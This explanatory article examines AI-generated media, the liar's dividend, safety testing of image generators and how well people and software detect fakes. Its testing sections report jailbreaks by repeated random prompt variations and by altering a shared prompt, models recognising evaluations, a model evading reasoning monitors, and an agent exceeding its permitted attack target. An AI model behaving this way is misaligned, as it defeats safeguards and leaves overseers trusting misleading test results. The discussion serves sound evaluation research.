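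The more successful parts of both campaigns relied on a false source. Readers had to believe that a document had leaked or that a journalist existed, and whether a person or a machine had written the text mattered much less. Correctly detecting that an article was AI-written would not have exposed the campaign, since many honest writers now use AI too. OpenAI found these operations through its own service, so its findings do not measure how many other operations use different models.

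### Calling real evidence fake

Convincing fakes also make it easier to deny real evidence, an effect the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called the liar's dividend. As people learn that recordings can be faked, a guilty person can more plausibly dismiss a real one.

In 2023, for example, Tesla's lawyers argued in a lawsuit over a fatal crash that recorded statements by Musk might be deepfakes. The judge called the argument deeply troubling and did not accept it. In August 2024 Donald Trump claimed that a real photograph of a crowd waiting for Kamala Harris had been made with AI, although thousands of people were there and many took their own pictures.

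The chance that a damaging recording is fake depends more on how common fakes are than on whether the politician denies it. Suppose that 1 per cent of such recordings are fake, that innocent politicians always deny them and that guilty ones do so 80 per cent of the time. A denial then raises the chance that the recording is fake only from 1 to 1.2 per cent. If 20 per cent of such recordings are fake, a denial raises the chance from 20 to 24 per cent.

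In *The Liar's Dividend*, Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested the strategy in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned of a real political scandal and then read a response in which the politician falsely called the story misinformation. When participants had read about the scandal in text, this response increased support for the politician and worked better than an apology or silence. It had little effect when they had seen a video. The experiments took place before convincing video generators were widely available, so denials of real videos may work better now.

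People already doubt real recordings that embarrass their own side. Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger asked Americans to judge real and fake political clips. About 58 per cent of Republicans but only 22 per cent of Democrats believed a real recording of Barack Obama privately promising Russia's president more flexibility after an election. For a real clip of Donald Trump getting the name of Apple's chief executive wrong, the figures were 51 per cent of Republicans and 87 per cent of Democrats. The gap between the parties was 36 percentage points for both clips, but the experiment did not measure how much of it existed before deepfakes.

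People can deny an accusation without claiming that the evidence is forged. In February 2026 a Tomahawk cruise missile hit an Iranian elementary school and killed more than 150 people, according to CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect*. Iran released video as evidence that the missile was American. Trump initially suggested that it could have belonged to another country, since the United States sells Tomahawks abroad. Proving such a video genuine would show what hit the school but not who fired it.

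CBS News also cites an estimate by Hany Farid, an expert on digital forgery, that half of the content widely viewed online is fake. Such figures, when widely repeated, may themselves increase the liar's dividend by giving people a reason to doubt whatever they see.

### Smaller effects on elections than forecast

Researchers found little evidence that generated content changed the results of the 2024 elections, although many commentators had expected deepfakes to mislead voters on a large scale. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1 per cent of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around that year's major elections. Some incidents were still serious. In January 2024, for example, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a call in which a clone of Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary.

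Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in elections around the world in 2024. Half were not meant to deceive. Kapoor and Narayanan judged that the deception in the other half would have been cheap to produce without AI, for instance with an actor, ordinary editing software or an old video under a false caption. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) warn in *Fit for Purpose?* that such simple edits can be as persuasive as deepfakes, although developers of detection tools often overlook them. Tests for generated content would miss a video of a past war with a new date, for example, because the footage is real.

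In an experiment by Barari and colleagues, nearly half of the participants who saw a deepfake of an invented scandal believed it, but audio and text versions were about as convincing. False claims were already plentiful, and most people who want to believe one will do so without a video. AI may still matter where a campaign lacks money or staff, or in smaller languages and local elections that few fact-checkers follow.

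All these studies count only the fakes that somebody noticed. Lin and colleagues use a database of 232 images and 173 videos, mainly from American politics, that were posted between 2018 and September 2025 and checked by journalists or other outsiders. It includes genuine pictures that people had wrongly called fake. Most of the fakes date from 2023 and 2024, but the database cannot show what share of political content was generated.

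The 2024 findings also do not show what happened in the American midterms of November 2026, when campaigns had access to much better video generators. As fakes become more convincing, fact-checkers will probably miss more of them, so a low count in 2026 would be weaker evidence of a small problem than the same count was in 2024.

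## What can safety tests before release rule out?

Quality scores barely reflect harmful output, so developers run separate safety tests before releasing a product. They usually publish the results in a system card, a document that describes a new model's risks and safeguards. One harmful picture in a test is enough to prove that the system can produce it, but a test that finds none proves much less. How much it proves depends on how many requests were tested, how closely they resembled real ones and how accurate the grading was.

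### Four places to stop a harmful picture

A developer can act on the training data, the model's behaviour, users' requests and the finished output. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes filters meant to keep explicit material, such as sexual content involving minors, out of the training data. Filters miss some items, and a model may also combine things it learned separately into a kind of picture that its training data did not contain.

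Further training can change how the model responds. ChatGPT Images 2.0 has a thinking mode, which reasons about a request and can search the web before producing a picture. OpenAI trained this mode to turn harmful requests into safe ones, according to its *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026).

The other two layers are separate programs around the model. In Images 2.5, a language model first checks each request against OpenAI's policies. A second model, the monitor, then examines the text together with any uploaded pictures, because a holiday photograph and a short instruction may be harmful only in combination. The monitor also examines the finished picture before the user sees it. For its video generator Sora 2, OpenAI also checks video frames and audio transcripts.

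### What OpenAI's tests found

To test Images 2.0, OpenAI ran 3,112 prompts designed to produce pictures that break its rules. An AI grader judged each picture ten times, and OpenAI used the consensus to identify the pictures that broke the rules. It then measured how many of those pictures each safety check would have caught. Thinking mode produced so few violating pictures that OpenAI ran the same prompts again to collect more.

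| Images 2.0 | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Judged to violate policy | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Of these, caught by the request check | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Of these, caught by the image check | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Of these, missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
| Missed, as a share of all pictures | 0.87% | 0.84% |

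Both modes let through a little under 1 per cent of the pictures. Thinking mode produced far fewer violating pictures, but the checks caught a smaller share of them, probably because the model had already dealt with the most obvious requests. The two checks complement each other well. Together they missed 27 pictures in standard mode and 58 in thinking mode, not far from the roughly 20 and 56 expected if their errors were independent.

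The two versions of Images 2.5 let through 1.09 and 1.41 per cent on a similar test, compared with 1.64 per cent for Images 2.0, but these differences were not statistically significant. In the better version, only 10 per cent of the sexual prompts led to a safe picture, but the checks blocked nearly all the rest and let through 0.52 per cent. The highest figure for any subject was 2.86 per cent, for prompts about violent and nonviolent wrongdoing.

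Neither card gives a rate for the opposite error, refusing harmless requests. Without that rate, the other figures are hard to judge, since a system that refused everything would let through no harmful pictures. In 2025 OpenAI tracked both errors for GPT-4o's image generator. It hired outside red teamers, people who try to make a system fail, and turned thousands of their conversations into automated tests. Google's 2025 model card for its chat model Gemini 3 Pro also covered unjustified refusals, but it gave only the change from the previous model, so readers could not tell how often either model wrongly refused.

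Tests are better at finding dangers than at ruling them out. For Images 2.0, OpenAI asked a bioweapons expert to examine generated pictures such as infographics. A few were accurate enough that they might have helped a novice, so the company added a stricter policy on biological content. It then tested the monitor on 772 such pictures and reported that the monitor's error rates were comparable to those of the company's text safeguards, but it did not publish the rates.

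### Three divided by the number of tests

Suppose a system fails on a share r of requests. The chance that n independent tests find no failure is (1 − r)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of r at which this chance has fallen to 5 per cent:

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives r ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Ten thousand clean tests therefore still allow a failure rate of 0.03 per cent, or 300,000 failures in a billion uses. The true rate could be much lower, or zero, but the tests cannot distinguish these cases. People create 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), so the same bound would allow 1.2 million failures a week. To show that the rate is below one in a million, a developer would need about three million clean tests.

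The bound is especially loose for small categories. On prompts about extremism, both versions of Images 2.5 let through 0.00 per cent. OpenAI does not state the number of prompts, but every percentage there is a multiple of 1/39, so there were probably 39. No failures in 39 tests is compatible with a failure rate as high as 7.4 per cent. The figure for sexual prompts fell from 2.07 per cent in Images 2.0 to 0.52 per cent in the better version of Images 2.5, which fits a fall from four pictures in 193 to one.

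The tests must also be independent. The 6,944 pictures from thinking mode came from 3,112 prompts, so they carry less information than 6,944 pictures from separate prompts would. If a test set consists of 100 ideas, each reworded 100 times, and the rewordings nearly always give the same result, its 10,000 tests give little more information than 100 independent tests would. The bound is then about 3 per cent instead of 0.03 per cent.

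### Requests that the testers did not try

The formula also assumes that the test requests come from the same distribution as users' requests. OpenAI acknowledges that its test requests do not, because it wrote them to provoke violations. The 1.09 per cent is therefore much higher than the rate for ordinary requests, but we can't use it to estimate the number of harmful pictures without knowing how often users make requests like those in the test. If they made 400,000 such requests a week, or one for every 10,000 images created, about 4,400 violating pictures would get through each week.

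A test can also miss a whole class of requests. Suppose one request in 1,000 is in a language that the testers left out, and the system fails on half of these. Its overall failure rate is 0.05 per cent, but tests in other languages would not reveal the problem, however many the system passed. The requests users make can also change quickly, as they did when Grok's users began asking for images of people in bikinis.

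Attackers are a bigger problem because they search for requests that work. If one prompt in ten million defeats the safeguards, a random test will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who finds it can use it repeatedly and share it. In June 2026, two months after OpenAI published its card for Images 2.0, the British company Mindgard got ChatGPT to produce sexualised and violent pictures by slightly altering a widely shared prompt, according to Capital FM's *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*. OpenAI said it had acted to stop this. TechCentral.ie notes that Britain's AI Safety Institute had earlier got around the safeguards of every system it tested.

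### Who grades the graders?

The grader in the Images 2.0 test cleared 2,427 of the 3,112 standard-mode pictures. If 2 per cent of those actually broke the rules and the checks also missed them, the number of harmful pictures let through would rise from 27 to about 76. Taking the consensus of ten judgements removes random errors, but not errors that the grader makes every time. If the monitor resembles the grader, it may make the same errors, and the test would then miss the pictures that most need attention.

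If a grader recognises only a share s of harmful outputs, the upper bound on the failure rate after n apparently clean tests becomes 3/(s × n). This share can differ greatly between groups of people. *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) discusses a classifier that OpenAI released to find previously unknown images of child sexual abuse. It recognised 61.3 per cent of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, against 84.5 to 90.3 per cent for the other racial groups. If a grader had the same weakness, 10,000 apparently clean tests would rule out only failure rates above 0.049 per cent for images of Black children, and above about 0.033 per cent for the group with the best detection. Rodriguez and colleagues credit OpenAI with publishing the gap. Other developers of such classifiers publish no comparable figures, so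 outsiders cannot tell whether theirs do better.

False alarms matter more when harmful output is rare. If ten outputs in a million are harmful and the grader wrongly flags one harmless output in 1,000, then for every million outputs it will flag about 1,000 harmless ones and at most ten harmful ones. People can correct the false alarms by reviewing everything the grader flags. To find the harmful outputs it missed, they also have to review a random sample of what it passed, and a small sample will probably contain none.

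### The same request a hundred times

Many tests generate one output per request, sometimes the model's most likely answer, but users can repeat a request. If a request produces a harmful picture 1 per cent of the time, one test will usually miss it, while someone who tries 100 times has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one.

Testing one output per request also cannot show how the risk is distributed across requests. For example, one system might fail 1 per cent of the time on every request, while another always fails on ten requests out of 1,000 and never on the others. Testing each system once on all 1,000 requests would find about ten failures in both. After 100 attempts at every request, the first system would have failed at least once on about 630 requests, and the second still on only ten. Blocking those ten requests would fix the second system, but the first needs a general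 repair. Mode collapse can make the risk harder to notice, because a model that nearly always gives the same safe answer may still occasionally give a harmful one.

Attackers can get past a model's refusals by repeating a request in different forms. For the 2024 paper *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, John Hughes, Sara Price and colleagues sent chatbots up to 10,000 random variations of each forbidden request. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 89 per cent of the requests and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 78 per cent. Those models are now old, but the experiment shows why a refusal rate measured on single attempts is a poor estimate of how well a model resists a determined user.

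### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Researchers can sometimes estimate the risk of a failure before they see one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones, Meg Tong and colleagues at Anthropic estimate the probability that a model will produce a harmful behaviour in response to each test request. Where the behaviour is a particular piece of text, they can calculate this probability by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, which lets them measure a chance of one in a billion without drawing a billion samples.

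The researchers then look at the riskiest requests. The statistics of extreme values suggests that the highest probability p among the requests rises predictably as the number of requests grows. The researchers plot the highest values on a transformed scale, −ln(−ln p), against the logarithm of the share of requests that exceed them. The points should lie close to a straight line, which the researchers extend to larger numbers of requests. On this line, −ln p for the riskiest request shrinks by the same factor whenever the number of requests grows tenfold.

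For example, suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behaviour, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. −ln p has fallen from 13.8 to 9.2, or to two thirds of its earlier value, and the forecast continues as follows.

| Number of requests | Chance that the riskiest one produces the behaviour |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
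| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 |

A developer who generated one answer to each of the first 1,000 requests would almost certainly see nothing wrong. Jones and colleagues forecast the risk of behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemistry and seeking power, for up to 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested. When they forecast how likely the riskiest request was to produce such a behaviour, about 86 per cent of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the value they later measured. These forecasts are imprecise, but far more informative than a test that finds no failures.

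The method still requires test requests that resemble real ones, and it doesn't account for attackers who invent a new kind of request. It is also harder to apply to pictures. Diffusion models give no exact likelihoods, and countless different pictures can break the rules, so a developer would have to estimate each probability by repeated sampling. A thousand samples per prompt cannot measure a probability far below one in 1,000.

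Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tested another approach in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They searched for inputs that lead to a rare output, then corrected for how much more often the search produced those inputs than normal use would. If the search makes an input 1,000 times as common, each failure on it counts as a thousandth of a failure. This worked better than random sampling on small language models. The method requires a precise description of how often each input occurs, which developers rarely have for the public's requests.

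### When the model recognises the test

All these estimates assume that the model behaves the same during tests and in use. A model that can tell it is being tested may behave differently. OpenAI uses the term metagaming for a model's reasoning about oversight or feedback outside the situation described in its prompt. A model needs such reasoning to get around monitoring deliberately, though the reasoning is not harmful in itself. Metagaming may also stop appearing in the model's written reasoning, which would make it harder to detect.

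OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, illustrate the limits of safety testing. OpenAI tested whether models given a very hard or impossible task would go beyond the target they had permission to attack. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. It told readers to consider the results together with the evidence that the model recognised tests.

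OpenAI's November 2026 system card for the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, reported more signs of such recognition, according to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). The new model was also better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz expects safety tests to become more misleading over time, so similar scores from a newer model would mean developers are losing ground.

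Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence if the model recognises the test, though recognition does not prove that it behaves worse elsewhere. If a model recognises 90 per cent of the tests and always behaves well in those, 10,000 clean results count as only 1,000, and the upper bound on the rate of bad behaviour rises from 0.03 to 0.3 per cent. If it recognises all of them, the results are no evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. One remedy is to build tests from real work. OpenAI tried to forecast Astra's misconduct by simulating its use on internal traffic from the coding tool Codex. Such tests are harder to recognise, and their requests are closer to those the model will receive.

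The concern that a model could plan around a test applies mainly to chatbots and agents. An image generator that only turns a prompt into pixels has no obvious way to do this, but image generators increasingly use a reasoning model to interpret the request first, as Images 2.0 does in its thinking mode.

### Safeguards that stay behind

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it without the developer's checks on requests and outputs, just as they can run it without filters against copying. The Images 2.0 results indicate how much may depend on these checks. In standard mode, 22 per cent of the adversarial prompts produced a violating picture without the checks, and 0.87 per cent did with them. OpenAI has not released those weights, but someone running a similar model without checks would get violating pictures at the higher rate.

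Users who have a model's weights also get its trained behaviour, but they can change that behaviour with further training. Filtering the original training data has a more lasting effect, because users have to supply what the model never learned. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by removing text about biological threats from the training data of language models. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such text, much longer than models with safeguards added after initial training. However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information if a prompt contained it.

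A test of the complete product is weak evidence about the safety of released weights. The developer has to test the model without the product's outer checks, and again after modifying it in the ways users are likely to. A failure found after release is also harder to fix, because the developer can publish a corrected version but cannot recall the copies people already have.

### Releasing in stages

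Developers argue that some failures will appear only in real use, so they should release a product gradually and watch what happens. OpenAI first released Sora 2 to a limited number of invited users. It restricted uploads of realistic pictures of people, blocked all video uploads and strictly moderated content involving minors. The company said it would adjust the system as it learned how people used it.

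Releasing a model to fewer users limits the damage while the developer learns. At a failure rate of 0.03 per cent, a trial with a million uses produces about 300 failures, compared with 300,000 in a billion uses. Real users also make requests that testers would not have thought of. To address biological risks in its image generators, OpenAI combines automatic blocking with later reviews of conversations, and suspends some accounts where it finds continuing misuse.

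The case for gradual release is strong when failures are visible and the developer can respond quickly. It is weaker for harms such as a sexual image of a real person, because correcting the system afterwards does not undo the harm to the first victim. The classifiers used for monitoring can also miss the same outputs as those used before release. Invited users may behave better than the wider public, so a trial without incidents, like a test without failures, does not rule out failures in wider use. A developer that plans to publish a model's weights can first offer the model through its own service, but after publication it can no longer see most of the requests.

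## Can people tell generated content from real?

Safeguards let some harmful output through, and some of it causes harm only if people believe it. Researchers test whether people can recognise generated content by asking them to label each item in a mixture of real and generated ones. Accuracy ranges from little better than guessing to 85 per cent, and much of this variation comes from the choice of items. Overall accuracy can also mislead because it depends on both how well people tell real items from generated ones and how readily they answer "generated".

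### Skill and suspicion

Suppose two people each judge 100 real and 100 generated pictures. Ana labels 50 of the generated pictures and 16 of the real ones as generated, while Ben labels 84 of the generated pictures and 50 of the real ones as generated. Both are right 67 per cent of the time, but Ana misses half the generated pictures and Ben mistakes half the real ones for generated.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use for such tasks, treats Ana and Ben as equally skilled. It assumes that each picture gives the viewer some impression of fakeness, and that the impressions from real and generated pictures form two bell curves of equal width. The viewer answers "generated" when the impression passes a threshold. Skill is the distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations:

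d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of generated items that the viewer calls generated, F is the share of real items that the viewer calls generated, and z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. Since z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1, Ana and Ben both have a d′ of about 1. A d′ of 0 means the viewer can't tell generated items from real ones. The viewer's threshold for calling an item generated determines response bias. Ben's threshold is lower, so he catches more generated pictures but also mislabels more real ones.

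Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, tested 192 people on images from the RRDataset collection. One group judged everyday scenes and the other judged sensitive ones, such as wars, disasters and political events. Both groups recognised about 80 per cent of the real images, but the everyday group recognised 58 per cent of the generated ones and the sensitive group only 40 per cent. Since the groups did equally well on real images, the gap reflects how well people could tell real images from generated ones. By the formula above, d′ was about 1.05 for everyday scenes and 0.56 for sensitive ones.

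These averages cover three versions of the images: the original files, copies the researchers sent through social platforms two to six times, and copies they printed or displayed and then scanned or photographed. They also cover two rounds of testing, one before participants saw a few examples and one after. The table gives results from the first round.

| Images | Generated images called generated | Real images called generated | d′ |
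|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday, original | 65% | 18% | 1.28 |
| Everyday, shared online | 47% | 28% | 0.49 |
| Everyday, scanned or photographed | 42% | 17% | 0.77 |
| Sensitive, original | 46% | 16% | 0.91 |
| Sensitive, shared online | 23% | 21% | 0.08 |
| Sensitive, scanned or photographed | 29% | 35% | −0.16 |

Once the sensitive images had passed through social platforms, people could hardly tell the real ones from the generated ones. They still got 79 per cent of the real ones right, because they rarely answered "generated" for either kind. Although 89 per cent of this group said they tended to choose "AI-generated" when unsure, their answers leaned towards "real", so asking people about their own bias is not a reliable way to measure it.

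The gap between everyday and sensitive scenes may be due to the models used rather than the subject matter. All the generated sensitive scenes came from two recent models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux.1, whereas the everyday ones also included output from much older models, such as ProGAN and Stable Diffusion 1.4.

### From 54 to 85 per cent

Images from newer models are harder to recognise as generated. In *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, Das reports for the research group Epoch AI that US adults identified about 71 per cent of images from early Midjourney models, but only 54 per cent of images from models released since 2025. Das describes the second figure as close to chance, but whether it is depends on how often people also call real photographs generated. If they do so 54 per cent of the time, they are guessing, and their d′ is 0. If they do so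 20 per cent of the time, their d′ is 0.94. The fall from 71 per cent does show that the newer images were harder to recognise if the same people judged old and new images in one mixed test, because they would have applied the same threshold to both.

Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, also found an accuracy of 54 per cent. The 165 users of an online test correctly identified 56 per cent of real photographs of men and women and 52 per cent of pictures from Midjourney v7, which gives a d′ of 0.19, so here people were nearly guessing on both kinds of picture. Pavão ran each prompt several times and kept the most realistic results. People who post fakes probably also choose the most realistic ones, so this is a sensible test of deception, but it does not measure how convincing a typical Midjourney picture is.

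A larger experiment produced a very different result. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, showed 1,664 people real portraits and portraits made with ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3 in July 2025. Average accuracy was 85.2 per cent, well above the 67 per cent or so that someone would have scored by always answering "generated", since two thirds of the pictures in the pool were generated. On phones, participants who said they relied on texture or a painting-like appearance were more accurate, which suggests that the two models had a recognisable style. Pavão's selection removed pictures that looked artificial or stylised.

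Accuracy also varied widely between people. Among phone users, it fell by about 0.6 percentage points with each year of age, or 24 points between the ages of 25 and 65. Among computer users, it fell by about 9 points over the same age range.

Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, in *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, analysed about 287,000 judgements from a Microsoft quiz taken by more than 12,500 people, who were right 62 per cent of the time. They did best on portraits and worse on landscapes, perhaps because people know faces so well.

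TechSpot describes an Australian test of 125 people, including 36 "super recognizers" with outstanding face-recognition ability. Ordinary participants scored slightly above chance, the super recognizers did only slightly better, and both groups were equally overconfident. In Kim and Kim's experiment, more confident people were more accurate. The two findings are compatible, because confidence may help predict which of two people will do better even if both overestimate themselves.

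### Five seconds of someone speaking

In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) tested whether people could tell real from fake videos of a single person speaking to a camera, an audience or an interviewer. Seven recent generators produced the fakes. An estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, completed 232 sessions, each with 30 muted five-second clips from the DF26 collection and two older ones. They correctly identified 52.6 per cent of the fakes in DF26 and 76.0 per cent of its real videos.

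The paper describes the first figure as near chance, but the volunteers called only 24 per cent of the real videos fake. If they had been guessing, they would have called about 24 per cent of the fakes fake too. They caught more than that, so they could tell real from fake to some extent, with a d′ of about 0.77. They did better on the older collections, where they recognised 74.5 and 69.8 per cent of the fakes and a similar share of the real videos, so the newer generators had made the task harder.

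Viewers recognised about three quarters of the clips from Grok Imagine 1.0 and Wan 2.6 as fake, but under half of those from Google's Veo 3.1. When the open model LTX 2.3 continued a video from a real first frame, viewers called 25 per cent of its clips fake, almost the same share as for real videos, so they could not tell the two apart.

Software did no better than the volunteers overall. The best of nine detectors had an AUROC of 69.7 per cent, which is the chance that it scores a random fake higher than a random real video. Under the bell-curve model, the volunteers' d′ corresponds to an AUROC of about 71 per cent. But the detectors and the volunteers made different errors. Several detectors did fairly well on the LTX clips, which people could not recognise as fake.

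The clips had no sound, so viewers could not notice a mismatch between voice and lips. They also showed strangers or public figures, whereas someone who knows the speaker personally may notice an unfamiliar gesture.

### Voices, text and conversation

Cloned voices are about as hard to recognise as fake as the most difficult pictures. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Nadine Lavan and colleagues (2025) found that listeners judged 58 per cent of clones and 62 per cent of real recordings to be human, a d′ of only 0.1. Listeners judged 41 per cent of artificial voices to be human when the voices did not copy a particular person.

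A fraudster also needs the voice to sound like the right person. Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid tested this separately in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025). Listeners thought a clone and a recording of the real speaker were the same person about 80 per cent of the time, but correctly identified a voice as generated only about 60 per cent of the time. Both studies used short recordings, so listeners could not ask the speaker questions.

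People who often use chatbots for writing can be much better at recognising generated text. Jenna Russell, Marzena Karpinska and Mohit Iyyer (2025) asked people to label 300 English non-fiction articles, half of them generated, and to explain their answers. People who rarely used chatbots did about as well as chance. Among five people who often used them for writing, the majority verdict was wrong on only one article, even though the set included text that a model had paraphrased or rewritten to seem more human. These experts noticed words and phrases that models overuse, formulaic structure, excessive formality and a lack of originality.

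This is the strongest evidence that people can recognise generated content reliably. It comes from a few selected experts reading whole articles, so it does not show how well they would do with a two-line message. Frequent users also learn the patterns in particular models' writing, and would have to keep learning as those patterns change.

People can ask questions in a conversation, but this may not help them tell a model from a person. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had participants chat by text with a person and a model at the same time for five minutes, then decide which was the person. A general tendency to answer "generated" could not affect this choice, because exactly one of the two was human. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to play a particular kind of person, participants chose it as the human 73 per cent of the time.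 They chose it much less often without that instruction.

The participants were therefore right only 27 per cent of the time, well below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. This means the model differed from the people, but participants misread the difference. Reversing every verdict would have given 73 per cent accuracy. The conversations were between strangers and the model is now old, so the result is weak evidence about whether a current model could impersonate someone's sister.

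### What training changes

In a study published in PNAS in June 2026, Amy Dawel and colleagues at the Australian National University taught people to spot generated faces by six general features. Many other lessons teach people to look for glitches, such as a malformed ear, which can disappear with the next version of a generator. Macdonald (2026), in *How to spot an AI-generated face, according to science*, lists the six features: generated faces tend to be more symmetrical, better proportioned and more attractive than real ones, and less expressive, distinctive and memorable. Participants' ability to spot generated faces almost doubled after the training. In some cases they reached "near-perfect accuracy", according to Yildirim (2026), in *Scientists Think This Is the Best Way to Detect AI Slop Imagery*.

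Learning to notice these features should stay useful for longer than learning to notice glitches, because the features come from the way generators combine patterns shared by many faces. But developers can train generators to produce more variety, and a fraudster can ask for a crooked nose or pick the least typical face from a batch. People who learn to look for these features could also become suspicious of real faces that are symmetrical and forgettable. Catching more fakes doesn't by itself show that people have become better at telling fake faces from real ones, since Ana could catch more just by adopting Ben's threshold.

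Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, measured both. They cite an earlier experiment in which training improved recognition of generated faces by nearly 20 percentage points but lowered accuracy on real faces by 5 points. In their own experiment, 32 US intelligence analysts judged 40 images, received 30 minutes of instruction and judged another 40. An expert showed them flaws such as distorted hands, waxy skin, objects that could not work and inconsistent shadows. Half the analysts saw the two sets of images in one order and half in the other.

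| Order | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Set A, then set B | 72% | 73% |
| Set B, then set A | 68% | 78% |

Kamali and colleagues report that training raised accuracy by 9 points overall and by 14.2 points on real images. These figures are too high, because they come from subtracting one group's improvement from the other's. If set A was 4.5 points easier than set B and training added 5.5 points on both, the group that saw set A first would improve by 1 point and the group that saw it second by 10, a difference of 9. Averaging the two groups' improvements cancels the difference in difficulty between the sets and gives a rise of about 5.5 points overall, 8 on generated images and 3 on real ones.

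The smaller improvement still looks genuine. In a separate analysis in the same paper, which did average the groups, d′ rose by 0.36 with no significant change in bias, so the analysts became more skilled without becoming much more suspicious. But all of them received the training, so practice may explain part of the gain. They also took the second test immediately after the lesson, on images from generators like those it covered, so it is unclear whether the benefit would last a few months or extend to a new generator.

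### Judging together

Taking a majority vote helps only if people are usually right. If five people each have an independent 70 per cent chance of judging an image correctly, their majority is right 84 per cent of the time. If each has a 40 per cent chance, as with Li and colleagues' generated sensitive scenes, the majority is right only 32 per cent of the time. A vote among five frequent chatbot users works because each is good at the task.

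On the Reddit forum r/RealOrAI, people discuss whether images and videos are real or generated, and a program then summarises their collective opinion. Elmas (2026), in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May*, examined 285 posts whose submitters knew the answer and revealed it only later. The community judged 72.3 per cent of them correctly. It missed 24 of the 119 generated items and called 55 of the 166 real ones generated, so it was more inclined to suspect items of being generated than Li and colleagues' participants, who tended to accept them as real.

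This suspicion grew during the year that Elmas studied. The odds that the community would call a real item generated rose by about 16 per cent a month. The community also seemed to catch more generated items, and its overall accuracy did not change significantly. This is what one would expect if people became readier to call items generated without getting better at telling them from real ones. Overall accuracy alone would not show the rise in false accusations.

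The 285 posts are not a random sample of what people see online. Submitters chose many of them to challenge the forum, and two thirds of such posts lacked either a confirmed answer or enough comments to be included.

### Outside the test

Participants in these studies know that some items are fake, and often about half are. Someone scrolling through a news feed usually isn't looking for fakes and will probably miss many that a participant would catch. People who stayed as suspicious as the DF26 volunteers would call many real videos fake. If one video in 20 were generated, only about a tenth of the videos they called fake would really be fake.

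People also spend less time on each item in daily life. Pavão's users took 7.3 seconds per picture on average, and their quick answers were close to guessing. Kellogg Insight's *Are we any good at spotting AI fakes* describes an experiment in which accuracy also varied widely with viewing time, scene complexity and the kind of flaw. But more time does not always help. The DF26 volunteers took longer over their wrong answers than their right ones, presumably because they hesitated over the convincing clips.

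However, most tests remove information that people could use in daily life, such as who posted a picture, what the caption claims and whether others photographed the same event. This context can also mislead, as it did when the employee at Arup saw several apparent colleagues on one call. Even on r/RealOrAI, where people can look up an item's source, only 4 per cent of the comments that gave reasons cited evidence about the source. Such evidence was about four times as common in the summaries of the community's arguments.

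## Can software tell generated content from real?

Software can detect differences that people do not notice, such as faint patterns in the pixels or a slightly unusual mix of words. In tests on long English texts, the best detectors now catch most generated passages and almost never mislabel human writing as generated. Detectors for pictures and video are much less reliable, especially on content from generators newer than the detector. On the DF26 clips of people speaking, for example, the best of nine detectors did no better than the volunteers.

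### What detectors look for

Most detectors are classifiers. Developers collect real and generated items and train a neural network to give the generated ones higher scores, much as GAN training does with the discriminator. Any item that scores above a chosen threshold counts as generated. A classifier will use any difference between the two collections, even an accidental one. If the real pictures are mostly landscapes and the generated ones mostly portraits, it may learn to recognise portraits. The company Pangram reduces this risk for its text detector by training it on human texts and generated texts that closely match them, as *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) explains.

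Other detectors test for traces of the generating process. Many generators build a picture at low resolution and then enlarge it, which can leave a faint repeating pattern. A Fourier transform, which splits a picture into waves of different frequencies, turns that pattern into isolated peaks. Some video detectors measure how a clip changes from frame to frame. These tests can work regardless of what the picture shows, but a new generator may leave different traces or none.

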